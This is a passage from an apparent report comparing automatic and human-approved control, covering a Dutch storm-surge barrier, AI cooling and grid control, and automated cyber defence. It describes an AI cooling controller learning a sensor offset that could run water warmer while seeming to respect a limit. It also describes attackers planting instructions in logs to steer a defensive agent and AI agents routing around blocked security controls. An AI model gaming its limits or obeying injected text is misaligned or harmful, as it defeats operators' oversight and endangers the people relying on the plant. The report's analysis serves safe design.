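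The barrier's reliability depends heavily on human repairs. Waasdorp examined its fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can combine to prevent a closure. Without human repair, the fault tree gives a non-closure probability of about 7 in 100. (One passage in the thesis prints 0.7, but 0.07 fits the rest of the arithmetic.) Waasdorp takes 1 in 100 as the figure with repair included. If both figures are right, staff would rescue about six of every seven closures that would otherwise fail.

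But nobody has checked the error rates assumed for those staff against their actual performance. Waasdorp recalculated non-closure for three levels of operator training, using the THERP rates:

| Operators' training | Estimated probability of non-closure |
|---|---|
| High | 0.004 |
| Nominal | 0.01 |
| Poor | 0.09 |

The middle value is 0.01 because Waasdorp scaled the results to match the legal limit, so the useful information is in the spread. On these assumptions, poorly trained operators would make the barrier nine times as likely to stay open, a larger effect than the choice of who makes the closing decision.

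Waasdorp also looked for causes of failure that the official analysis omits, and listed 58 candidates, from pandemics that leave too few staff to knowledge lost as engineers retire. Maintenance can leave hidden faults. In one case, staff serviced a water pump but did not test it afterwards, and only discovered that it didn't work when they needed it.

Four experts then estimated how much omitted events would add to the risk. Their combined answers gave a non-closure probability of 0.31 to 0.34, which Waasdorp warns against taking literally. The warning is justified, because the formula gives every event the full baseline risk of 1 in 100 before adding the experts' increase. The published results imply about 36 events, so the formula would have produced about 0.30 even if the experts had thought none of them mattered. Counting the baseline once and adding the experts' typical increase of 5%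 of the baseline per event gives a little under 3 in 100. That is still almost three times the legal limit, though the estimate relies on four people's opinions about events that may overlap.

The experts also disagreed about human decisions. Most treated them as a source of risk, but one gave negative numbers, meaning that human decisions make a closure more likely to succeed. Waasdorp concludes that the omitted factors could raise the estimated probability of failure tenfold or cut it by up to half. Rijkswaterstaat's reliability experts said in 2022 that the official analysis missed important kinds of failure and was too poor to validate. The analysis has more than 1,200 pages of fault trees, and Mooyaart found the current version impossible to understand because nobody had kept its documentation up to date.

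Nobody can therefore say with confidence how often the barrier would fail. The evidence reasonably supports letting a computer decide when to close it, but offers much less support for the idea that doing so removed human error. The remaining errors are mostly in maintenance, repair and the failure estimates themselves.

### Weighing the costs of approval

An institution can compare automatic action with human approval without first settling whether people or machines are more reliable in general. It needs to know what each kind of error costs and how often it occurs. Take a system that raises an alarm and proposes an action, such as disconnecting a server, and let:

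- p be the chance that the alarm is true;
- B be the loss caused by waiting for approval when the alarm is true;
- w be the share of right actions that a reviewer wrongly rejects;
- L be the further loss when that happens;
- F be the cost of a wrong action;
- r be the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops in time.

In automatic mode the system acts on every alarm, and the institution suffers a loss of F whenever the alarm is false. If p is the probability that an alarm is correct, the expected loss per alarm is (1 − p)F.

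In approval mode, a true alarm costs B for the wait and, in a share w of cases, a further L. A false alarm costs F only if the reviewer fails to catch it. The expected cost per alarm is p(B + wL) + (1 − p)(1 − r)F.

Subtracting the cost of the missed false alarms from both sides shows that automatic action costs less when:

p(B + wL) > (1 − p)rF

The left side is the harm the reviewer causes by delaying or blocking correct actions, and the right side is the harm the reviewer prevents by stopping wrong ones.

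Suppose a hospital estimates that 90% of its alarms are true (p = 0.9), that waiting costs 10,000 euros (B), that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of right actions (w = 0.05) at a further loss of 100,000 euros (L), and that a wrong action costs 200,000 euros (F). These figures are invented. The result depends on the catch rate:

| Expected amount per alarm, in euros | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
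| What the reviewer costs, p(B + wL) | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| What the reviewer saves, (1 − p)rF | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| Total cost in automatic mode | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total cost in approval mode | 23,500 | 17,500 |
| Cheaper mode | Automatic | Approval |

The two modes cost the same at a catch rate of 0.675. A hospital that has never measured what share of errors its reviewers catch therefore cannot tell which mode is cheaper, even if it knows all the other figures exactly.

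The share of true alarms, p, matters just as much. If only half the alarms were true, the reviewer would cost 7,500 euros per alarm and save 10,000 even with a catch rate of 0.1. Real emergencies are rare, so a detector that classifies most events correctly may still produce mostly false alarms. The institution should estimate p from the alarms it has received, not from the supplier's accuracy figure.

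At the Maeslant barrier, waiting does almost no harm as long as the team answers before the closure has to begin, so B is close to zero. F, the lost shipping from a needless closure, is a few million euros. L, the damage from a flood in and around Rotterdam, would be vastly larger. Because of that difference, even a very small chance that a reviewer wrongly refuses to close the barrier can outweigh the savings from all the needless closures the reviewer would prevent. This is a better argument for automatic closure than CGI's figure of 1 in 1,000, because it holds even if people are quite reliable.

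### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only alarms that the system raises. If BOS failed to recognise a dangerous storm, it would propose no closure for a reviewer to approve. The formula also leaves out closures that start and then stall. These failures matter most at the barrier, and the team is there largely to deal with them. An institution that removes its reviewers to save time may also lose the people who would have noticed that the system had failed to raise an alarm.

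The formula also uses averages. A wrong action that usually costs 200,000 euros may, very occasionally, cut off an intensive-care unit and kill patients. Multiplied by its small probability, that outcome can barely affect F, yet a hospital may reasonably refuse to run the risk at all. It can first set a limit on the worst outcome, then compare average costs only among the options within that limit. Such a limit can also be a reason not to require human approval, since the worst outcome at the barrier is a flood that follows a refusal to act.

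The formula also leaves out legitimacy. People who lose electricity or find a door locked may accept a mistake more readily from an official who can explain it than from a machine, and the law may require a person to make the decision regardless of the averages. Some will answer that the public cares more about flood protection than about who closes the gates. The Dutch arrangement partly addresses both concerns, because elected governments and their engineers set the rule openly and in advance, and the machine only applies it.

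An attacker can change the figures. Someone who learns what triggers an automatic disconnection can trigger it on purpose, so that p falls just when the institution is relying on it. The attacker can also flood reviewers with alarms until r falls too. Storms do not adapt to the barrier's thresholds, so past storms remain a fair guide to future ones, whereas past intrusions are not a fair guide to future intrusions.

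### Why these results do not carry over to AI

BOS and BESW perform a narrow task. They use a limited set of measurements, physics governs the hazard, and they have one main action. Engineers wrote down in advance what the systems should do, so other engineers could compare the behaviour with the design and find the flaw in the pump rules. Once corrected, such a rule stays corrected until someone changes the software.

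A trained model has no such document. A designer can state what the model should do without being able to identify the part that does it. Good results on past storms would also be weak evidence of how the model would perform in an unprecedented one. Retraining can change its behaviour in cases nobody meant to alter, so evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

BESW can run pumps, move doors and fill gates, and a proof can cover the sequences of those actions that its model allows. Nobody lists an AI agent's possible actions in advance, so engineers have no complete set of sequences to check. They can still verify operating limits on an agent, such as a rule that stops it from opening a gate while the water outside is too high. That would show that the agent cannot take one harmful action, but not that it chooses well among the remaining actions.

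The barrier's history also suggests that reliability figures for AI deserve scepticism. Its designers had a fixed task, detailed specifications and methods borrowed from the nuclear industry, and a later estimate was still 100 times worse than the limit they had designed for. A supplier that offers a similar figure for an AI agent should be able to show which failures it counted, what it assumed about the staff, and who checked the calculation.

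When there are hours to decide, an institution may not need to delegate the decision to AI. It could use a trained model to improve the forecast and leave the decision to a fixed rule with a published threshold, like the barrier's. Engineers could then verify the rule, and staff could compare each forecast with the water level that followed. A bad forecast could still close the gates needlessly or leave them open during a surge, so the operational team would need a source of water-level data independent of the model.

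## Letting AI run power, water and building plant

The computers at the Maeslant barrier follow written rules, but trained models now adjust some physical equipment. The best-documented case is the cooling of data centres, which house large numbers of servers. Errors matter less in cooling than in flood defence, because a slightly wrong setting mostly wastes electricity. How much a hospital or a water utility can learn from this case depends on where in the plant the AI is placed and what it can change from there.

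### The layers of plant control

Engineers often use the Purdue model to sort a plant's control equipment into levels, from the machinery up to the head office. The first three columns below follow guidance led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies. The last column adds what an AI at each level could alter.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use | What the AI could change |
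|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | None on the device; its readings train models elsewhere | Nothing |
| 1 | Local controllers, each regulating one process | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or maintain a known safe state | The equipment itself |
| 2 | Supervisory systems, from which operators run a process | Models that notice early signs of a fault and alert operators | Nothing if it only sends alerts; the local controllers' targets if it can write to them |
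| 3 | Site management systems and plant records | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators | What staff repair, and when |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse exported plant data | Plans and reports, unless the network gives them a route back to the plant |

Engineers call a target of this kind a setpoint. An AI at level 2 might change the setpoint for chilled water from 6°C to 7°C and leave the local controller to work the valves. Engineers can easily add a check here by programming the local controller to reject any setpoint outside its permitted range.

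The agencies prefer the plant to push data out to the AI, because a permanent connection into the plant could also let an attacker in. But an institution may acquire AI at the lower levels without deciding to, because some suppliers now build it into their devices. The agencies advise buyers to make sure their contracts let them control when those features can be switched off.

### From advice to control at Google

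In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. The staff decided whether to use each recommendation, so the system worked in approval mode. It cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

By 2018 the system was changing the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators suggested this because they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Every five minutes the AI reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the one that should use the least energy within its safety constraints. The data centre's local control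 system then checks the instructions and carries them out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

1. The AI estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
2. Two separate layers check each instruction. The AI's own software applies limits that the operators have set, and the local control system applies its own.
3. The AI, which runs in the cloud, stays in constant communication with the equipment.
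4. Software continuously monitors whether the AI is keeping within its constraints.
5. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically moves to a neutral state.
6. That transfer is gradual, to avoid a sudden change in the cooling.
7. Conventional rules are ready to run the plant whenever it leaves AI control.
8. Operators can override the AI at any time.

Some of the safeguards depend more on the AI than others. The confidence test won't stop a bad instruction if the model is confident in it, but the local controller still can. This is veto mode because operators can override the AI, and cooling changes slowly enough to give them a reasonable chance to do so.

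Over nine months of direct control, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling, compared with past performance, rose from 12% to around 30%. That is less than the 40% reported for the advisory system, though the two figures may not be comparable. Google had confined the AI to a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings for safety. The figures suggest that the AI could save a good deal of energy without staff carrying out every change, but they don't show that it saved more by acting than by advising.

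The figures also come from the company. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that researchers criticised the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

### Trials at a university and a mixed-use building

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of two later trials. DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested a related system at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In both places the AI ran the chiller plant, which makes the cold water that cools the air.

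The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The team discarded the first two hours after every changeover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. It kept within the plant's performance limits about as often as the conventional controller. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so the AI was compared with a better controller than most buildings have.

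The savings were smaller in hot weather with heavy demand, when the plant ran close to full capacity and the AI had fewer choices. An emergency would often resemble those hours more than a mild autumn day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two trials as evidence for learned control of cooling, but notes that they are field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

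A water utility could test an AI on its pumps in much the same way, by alternating days between the AI and its existing controls and comparing days of similar demand. The clinic is the closest comparison to a hospital in these trials. However, the building managers set their limits to keep occupants comfortable and the equipment safe, so the result is weak evidence about ventilation in an operating theatre.

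The team gave the AI 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the results. A limit on an action might be the lowest water temperature the AI may request from a chiller. Software can check such a request before sending it, so the AI never breaks the limit. A limit on a result, such as the temperature the water actually reaches, is harder to guarantee because the AI has to predict the result. The AI therefore rejects any action whose predicted result is too close to the limit, and leaves a wider margin when it is less certain.

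Writing the limits was difficult because building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every one in advance. Some limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. The conventional controller took over when this happened or when the AI exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Either company could also switch the AI off, and Trane then had to flip a switch by hand before the AI could resume.

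Early versions of the model predicted energy use well but did not account for the effect of the AI's own actions, because the conventional controller had rarely varied its settings and the records showed little of what happened when they changed. An ordinary accuracy test did not reveal this fault. The team found it by changing one setting at a time in the model, such as the number of chillers running, and comparing the prediction with what engineers knew would happen. A public body buying such a system could ask to see this kind of test as well as the overall accuracy figure.

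### Cooling by 2026

Most data-centre operators are still reluctant to hand control to AI. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked roughly 600 operators which operational decisions they would allow a suitably trained AI to make. While 71% would let it analyse sensor data and prioritise alarms, only 31% would let it adjust settings within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. The survey did not specify the type of AI, and the figures measure operators' trust, not how many sites use AI.

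Jacquie Davis, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which ran the survey, told Network World's Dubie that many operators are far from handing over many control tasks. Part of the reason may be that they have little evidence to judge by. Donnellan and colleagues report that operators with experience of specialised AI tend to keep their results private for fear of losing a competitive advantage. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) adds that the published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve.

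Academic research fills only some of this gap. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control. In 18, the researchers tested their method only in simulation, and in five they used physical hardware or a working facility. The counts are rough because one person classified the studies from their abstracts. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites energy savings of 14–21% from a learned controller in a production data centre.

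Suppliers now sell both advice and control. Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 account of Google's system, runs the company Phaidra. Its *Breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management* lists a product from March 2026 that assists data-centre operators and technicians, and its *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* promotes "agentic liquid cooling".

### Grid control rooms

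In electricity control rooms, the AI described in public documents from 2025 and 2026 mostly advises operators. One common problem is congestion, when too much power flows through a line. Operators can relieve it by changing the connections at substations to reroute the power. Even a small grid has so many possible combinations that a person can consider only a few, which makes a trained model appealing.

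*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools deployed in a control room. It offers several plans for relieving congestion and leaves operators in full control. Staff at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, shed load by hand in 2021. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) similarly describes trained models that give operators forecasts and real-time recommendations so that they can decide faster. Slides from a US national laboratory also present AI as an assistant that handles alarms and guides operators (Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*).

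Language-model agents have entered grid work through planning studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a system at the French grid operator RTE that connects agents to a grid simulator. One agent proposes the steps of a study, a person approves the plan, and other agents run the simulations. In early tests, the system could load a network, disconnect parts of it one at a time and report which limits this would violate. Picault and Goubet have not yet published success rates, and they want people to validate critical actions. A mistake produces a wrong study, which does harm only if someone relies on it.

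Researchers have tested more independent controllers on simulated grids. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a series of competitions run by RTE and its partners, called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants' programs changed substation connections to keep a simulated grid working. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that trained controllers can do well on these tests, but operators must be able to audit their recommendations before using them in a real control room. A simulator can test a controller only on problems that the simulator's designers thought to include, so a good score might have been weak evidence of how a controller would have handled the Iberian blackout.

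None of these control-room tools switches live grid equipment by itself. Most of the equipment that acts without a person is older technology, such as relays. If Dragos is right about early deployments at battery, solar and wind farms, AI is gaining authority over individual energy sites sooner than over the grid that connects them.

### The December 2025 guidance

Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC led the work on this voluntary guidance. In its announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) advised operators to adopt AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

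The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning decisions that protect people and property from physical harm. A language model could help plan maintenance, for example, but it should not decide whether a pump is safe to restart. The agencies give this advice because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and language models can invent plausible but false information. Engineers also want a safety device to respond to the same conditions in the same way every time. The agencies note that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers.

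For AI in general, the agencies advise operators to limit active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They cite safety and delay, since an AI system may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. Elsewhere in the guidance, they warn that a model may become less accurate as the plant changes, and that staff may be unable to work out why it made a decision. False alarms can distract operators or cause needless shutdowns. Staff who rely on the AI may also lose the skill to run the plant without it.

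The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger a human decision. This is more demanding than appointing someone to supervise the AI, because engineers have to decide in advance which conditions should interrupt it.

The third recommendation is to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI control, such as when the AI's performance falls too low. The guidance gives no numbers, since a dam and a ventilation system need different ones. It also recommends that operators first consider whether an established technology would meet their needs. That advice would favour a simple rule for tasks such as the automatic reactor switching that the Iberian inquiry recommended.

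### The argument for closed-loop control

In closed-loop control, the AI measures, decides and acts without a person carrying out each change. A good argument for it is that no operator could properly check all of the AI's decisions alongside a normal job. A system that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. In Google's trials with Trane, each decision could involve 12 settings, or almost 3,500 values a day, and the AI considered up to 100,000 combinations before choosing one. Google's operators found even carrying out the AI's advice too laborious. If operators had to approve each change, they would probably either approve without looking or stop using the system.

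On this view, enforced limits and an automatic fallback protect the plant better than a human approver does because they work equally well at any hour. The agencies' own warning that problems can escalate before anyone notices somewhat supports this view.

The argument is persuasive for cooling because sensors soon reveal a bad setting and the conventional controller can take over. It is much weaker where one action can do lasting harm, such as releasing untreated wastewater into a river. An operator may have only one such action to approve all week and can give it proper attention.

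A middle course is for people to approve the range of settings and each new version of the model, then let the AI choose within that range. This would keep a human in command without hundreds of approvals a day, but the institution would have to control how often the model changes. In the trials with Trane, the model retrained every day, so people would have had to approve a new version daily. The AI also made about 5% of its decisions partly to learn from the results. A hospital may reasonably forbid such experiments in rooms with patients, even if the AI then learns more slowly.

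### A worked example: an isolation room

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI that Sharma and Pursiainen cite, distinguishes between putting AI inside a safety function and using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. With the second arrangement, engineers can base their safety case on a simple device instead of having to prove that a trained model will always behave well.

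A hospital isolation room for a patient with an airborne infection can show how this works. The ventilation keeps the room's pressure lower than the corridor's, so that air flows in when the door opens and contaminated air stays inside. An AI adjusts two fans every five minutes to save energy. The supply fan blows air into the room, and the extract fan removes it. The figures below are invented, and a real hospital would take its figures from its ventilation standards.

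| Protection | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | The extract fan never runs below 50% of full speed, and the supply fan never runs above 70% | The local controller, which refuses any other request |
| Reversion threshold | If the room leaves the range of 20–24°C, or is less than 5 pascals below corridor pressure, for two minutes, conventional controls take over from the AI | Supervisory software that the AI cannot change |
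| Independent safety function | If the room is less than 2 pascals below corridor pressure for 20 seconds, the extract fan goes to full speed, the supply fan drops to its minimum and an alarm sounds | A pressure switch and a relay |

If the AI tries to save energy by requesting an extract speed of 30%, the local controller rejects the request. This kind of error is the simplest to prevent because a single number is out of range.

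Now suppose the AI sends the controller settings of 50% extract and 70% supply. The controller accepts both because each is within its limit. But the extract filter is clogged, so less air leaves the room than the AI predicted, and the pressure rises almost to that of the corridor. After 20 seconds the pressure switch triggers the relay, which restores the inward flow of air. The relay needs no information about the filter or the AI's reasoning to do this. The operating limits alone would not have detected the fault, because they apply to fan speeds and not to the resulting pressure.

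The protections can still fail together. Suppose the AI, the supervisory software and the pressure switch all take their readings through the same small tube in the wall. The tube becomes blocked, so the reading stays at 8 pascals below corridor pressure. The AI slows the extract fan to its permitted minimum, the real pressure difference disappears, and contaminated air drifts into the corridor while every display looks normal. Although the relay was independent of the AI, it relied on the same faulty reading. Giving the switch its own tube and sensor, and testing them separately, would remove this weakness.

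Something similar could have happened in the trials with Trane. The water in the main supply pipe had an upper limit of 45°F (about 7°C). A sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main pipe, and the AI learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F while the main sensor still read 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, and it may well have been. But if the main sensor was the one reading too low, the AI had learned to run the water 2°F too warm without appearing to break the limit. Slightly warm cooling water was unlikely to harm anyone, but the same behavior would be dangerous in a room that relies on an accurate pressure reading.

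The limit may also stop suiting the room, and another sensor would not help with that. Suppose staff move the infectious patient out and bring in someone with a weakened immune system, who needs the pressure kept higher than the corridor's to keep germs out. If nobody updates the ventilation settings, the AI will keep the pressure lower than the corridor's and draw corridor air towards the new patient. The controller, the software and the relay will all register normal operation. The hospital therefore has to make someone responsible for changing the limits whenever the use of the room changes, and for confirming the new limits before the patient arrives.

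## Letting AI respond to cyberattacks

The case for letting software act without waiting for a person is strongest in cyberattacks, because some intruders now use AI agents that issue commands faster than anyone can type.

### How fast intruders move

Security companies usually measure breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the company's first such figure, from 2018, as almost two hours. Its competitor ReliaQuest found a similar average for 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. Other companies have timed whole attacks, including one described in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network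 in Under 10 Hours* (2026).

| Interval | Time | Measured by | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to a second system, 2025 | 29 minutes on average; 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike | Security software |
| First access to a second system, 2025 | 34 minutes on average; 4 minutes at the fastest | ReliaQuest | AI-assisted incident response |
| First access to theft of data, fastest cases | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks | Security equipment and software |
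| Theft of data, fastest case in 2025 | 6 minutes | ReliaQuest | AI-assisted incident response |
| Whole intrusion by an attacker using AI agents | Under 10 hours | Palo Alto Networks | Security equipment and software |
| Whole attack by an AI agent on a decoy system | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Amazon | Cloud computing |

Every company in the table sells something that customers might buy because they fear attacks. The companies also measure different customers in different ways, which may explain why ReliaQuest's fastest theft took one-twelfth as long as Palo Alto's fastest cases. Amazon's agent attacked a decoy that the company had set up to attract intruders, so its time may not apply to a defended network. Still, rival companies agree that attacks are getting faster.

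The newest evidence comes from CrowdStrike's investigation of an attacker who used AI agents against at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina in 2026. In one network, security controls blocked an agent's first attempt, and the agent switched to another approach 29 seconds later. Seventeen minutes after that, it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike's president considers breakout time obsolete because there is "no gap left to measure". He was speaking at the company's own conference, and CrowdStrike's latest published average breakout time is still 29 minutes.

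The time a hospital has to respond to an intruder depends on how many barriers stand between the first compromised computer and systems where an intrusion could harm patients, such as medication records. The hospital should not treat breakout time as that limit, because reaching a second computer may do patients no harm. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) summarises an annual report in which Microsoft, which also sells security products, says that AI has cut some stages of an attack from days to minutes. Microsoft also says in the report that the core failure its own testers exploit is accounts with too much access, an old problem that has nothing to do with AI. Removing unnecessary access can slow an intruder down and give people longer to decide, whichever mode of oversight the hospital chooses.

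### How fast public bodies respond

Published response times from public bodies are scarce, and most measure how long an intruder went unnoticed. CISA, the US cyber security agency, traced an intrusion at a large federal agency back to 11 July 2024. Security software raised an alert on 15 July, but nobody at the agency noticed it. Staff discovered the intrusion on 31 July, after further alerts, and had contained it by about the next day.

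A Nevada state employee accidentally let an intruder into the state's systems on 14 May 2025. By August the intruder was moving across them, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. Restoring services took 28 days, the governor's press secretary announced (Meny, 2025, *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*).

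The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit run by volunteers, has published a more detailed timeline of an attack in September 2026 that AI agents largely carried out. DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine hours to contain it. DIVD is not a public body, and its team had to assemble in person, but a small town council may be no better staffed at night.

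These cases support delegation to different degrees. DIVD detected its intruder quickly, and almost all of its delay came afterwards. An institution that detects an attack in 19 minutes has 10 minutes left before the average intruder reaches a second system. Software that isolates the first computer within a minute would leave 9 minutes to spare, but if an analyst needs 12 minutes to confirm the attack first, the isolation comes too late.

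In the federal case, the software raised an alert on 15 July, but nobody acted on it for 16 days. Automatically isolating the server that day would have removed only one of the intruder's footholds. CISA found that the intruder was already using another server by 14 July, and that server had no such software. An analyst who read the alert on 15 July might have achieved more by searching for the rest of the intrusion.

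Nevada's protective software automatically dealt with a malicious program, but a hidden backdoor stayed active afterward, according to Route Fifty's *Report blames Nevada hack on employee downloading malware* (2025). Staff who see an alert marked as resolved may stop looking for remaining threats.

Waiting for human approval can also delay a response by hours simply because staff are offline. *To be xor not to be*, by the security company Darktrace, describes a customer that had set Darktrace's response tool to wait for human confirmation. After a breach, the customer took a few hours to isolate an infected device by hand, probably because its staff were not yet online in the early morning. Darktrace claims that automatic mode would have prevented the attack entirely, but it sells the tool and the claim is untested. Still, it is fairly common for approval requests to go unanswered at that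 hour.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a response that needs a person's decision can go no faster than that person, however much AI speeds up the analysis. If the reviewer cannot check the AI's work in the time allowed, the review delays the response without making it safer. Institutions can slow the AI or narrow its task until people can review its work, or they can admit that the AI is deciding and design the safeguards accordingly. For the second option, they need to know exactly what the AI does after an alarm.

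### From alarm to rollback

Most automated responses follow the same sequence. Suppose that at 2 a.m. a laptop in a hospital's finance office starts trying to log in to dozens of servers.

1. **Detection.** Software on the laptop records its activity and reports the failed logins to a central system.
2. **Scoring.** The central system compares the activity with known attacks and with the laptop's usual behaviour, then gives the event a score of 92 out of 100. This is not a 92% chance of an attack unless the hospital has checked past scores against what turned out to be true.
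3. **Choice of action.** The system can isolate the laptop, disable the user's account, block traffic to the servers or shut down a service under attack. Isolation is the narrowest of these if the trouble is confined to one machine. If the intruder has stolen the user's password, they can carry on from another computer until someone disables the account.
4. **Execution.** The system sends the command and checks that it has worked. Security software usually isolates a computer by cutting every connection except its own, so that staff can still examine the machine and release it.
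5. **Rollback.** An analyst discovers that a technician was running an authorised test, and reconnects the laptop. This step requires a record of how things stood before the action, and a working route to the machine.

In this example, the false alarm interrupts a test at the hospital. The same sequence could interrupt surgery if the computer were in an operating theatre, so the third step deserves the most attention.

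### Fixed playbooks and agents that choose

Many institutions already automate the third step with a playbook, a written set of rules that assigns a response to each kind of alarm. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, Balsillie School, Canada, 2026) distinguishes playbooks from what it calls agentic defence. A playbook carries out a response people chose in advance, however fast it runs. An agentic system assesses the situation and chooses among several permitted responses without asking anyone at the time. The paper describes most current systems as rule-bound and fully agentic ones as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

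Companies are giving AI more autonomy. An analyst at TheCube Research surveyed 330 IT professionals in May 2026 about AI in network management, and 28.5% reported using it for autonomous actions. The share was about 20% in his earlier surveys, according to TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma*. The survey covered more than security, and an "autonomous action" could be as minor as restarting a router.

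The difference between the two methods matters when the playbook's author did not foresee a situation. A playbook that isolates any computer scoring above 90 will isolate the on-call pharmacist's laptop if it scores above 90. An agent could check the rota, see that she is the only pharmacist on duty, and block the laptop from reaching the servers while leaving her access to prescriptions, but it could also misread the rota.

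An intruder can also exploit an agent's flexibility. A defensive agent reads logs, file names and messages, some of which the intruder may have written. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* warns about hostile instructions in such material. An intruder who cannot reach the medication server might still use such instructions to make the agent disconnect it. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations.

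One compromise is to let the agent propose an action and have software with fixed rules check and execute it. Jonathan Lebert of the consultancy Booz Allen recommends this arrangement in TechTarget's article. Jim Frey, an analyst at Omdia, objects in the same article that people have to update static rules by hand, a weakness of earlier automated systems. Updating the rules by hand may also help a public institution, because someone has to approve each extension of the agent's authority.

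Yazdinejad and colleagues set out what such limits should contain. Their "autonomy envelope" has four parts:

- a list of permitted actions, such as isolating part of a network;
- a list of equipment that the system may never alter by itself, such as protection relays;
- a time limit, after which a person must renew the action;
- a safe state to enter if the sensors fail or confidence drops.

They add a rule for handing over to people. The system must escalate if

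t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

where t is the elapsed time, T is the time limit, and the three values marked τ are thresholds that the operator sets. Externality means the effect on other organisations. Exceeding a single limit is enough. Suppose a hospital sets T at 30 minutes and the confidence threshold at 0.9. An agent that is 97% confident may isolate a laptop, but after half an hour it has to call someone. If the same action would also cut off a neighbouring clinic, it has to call at once.

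Confidence is the weakest part of the rule because the system being controlled usually reports its own. If an agent is confident but wrong about an attack, the confidence test will not make it escalate, whereas a ban on touching the intensive-care network works however confident the agent is. When a limit is exceeded, the system must either ask for authorisation or continue with reduced authority. The paper is conceptual and its power-grid scenario is invented, so it offers a checklist but no evidence that the thresholds work.

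### When the defence causes the outage

The same command may isolate an office laptop or a hospital's medication server, and either action may take the same few seconds to undo. Isolating the laptop by mistake loses someone an hour's work, but a mistake with the server can leave nurses across the hospital unsure which patients have had which drugs.

Defensive software has caused this kind of harm without any attacker. On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus product made it mistake an essential Windows file for a virus. The software removed the file automatically, as it was designed to do with viruses, and computers running a common version of Windows XP stopped working properly. The Associated Press reported at the time that hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating some emergency patients.

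The larger failure of 19 July 2024 began when CrowdStrike sent its customers a small update meant to help its software recognise new attacks. An error in the update, rather than a mistaken response to an attack, crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike says it withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures.

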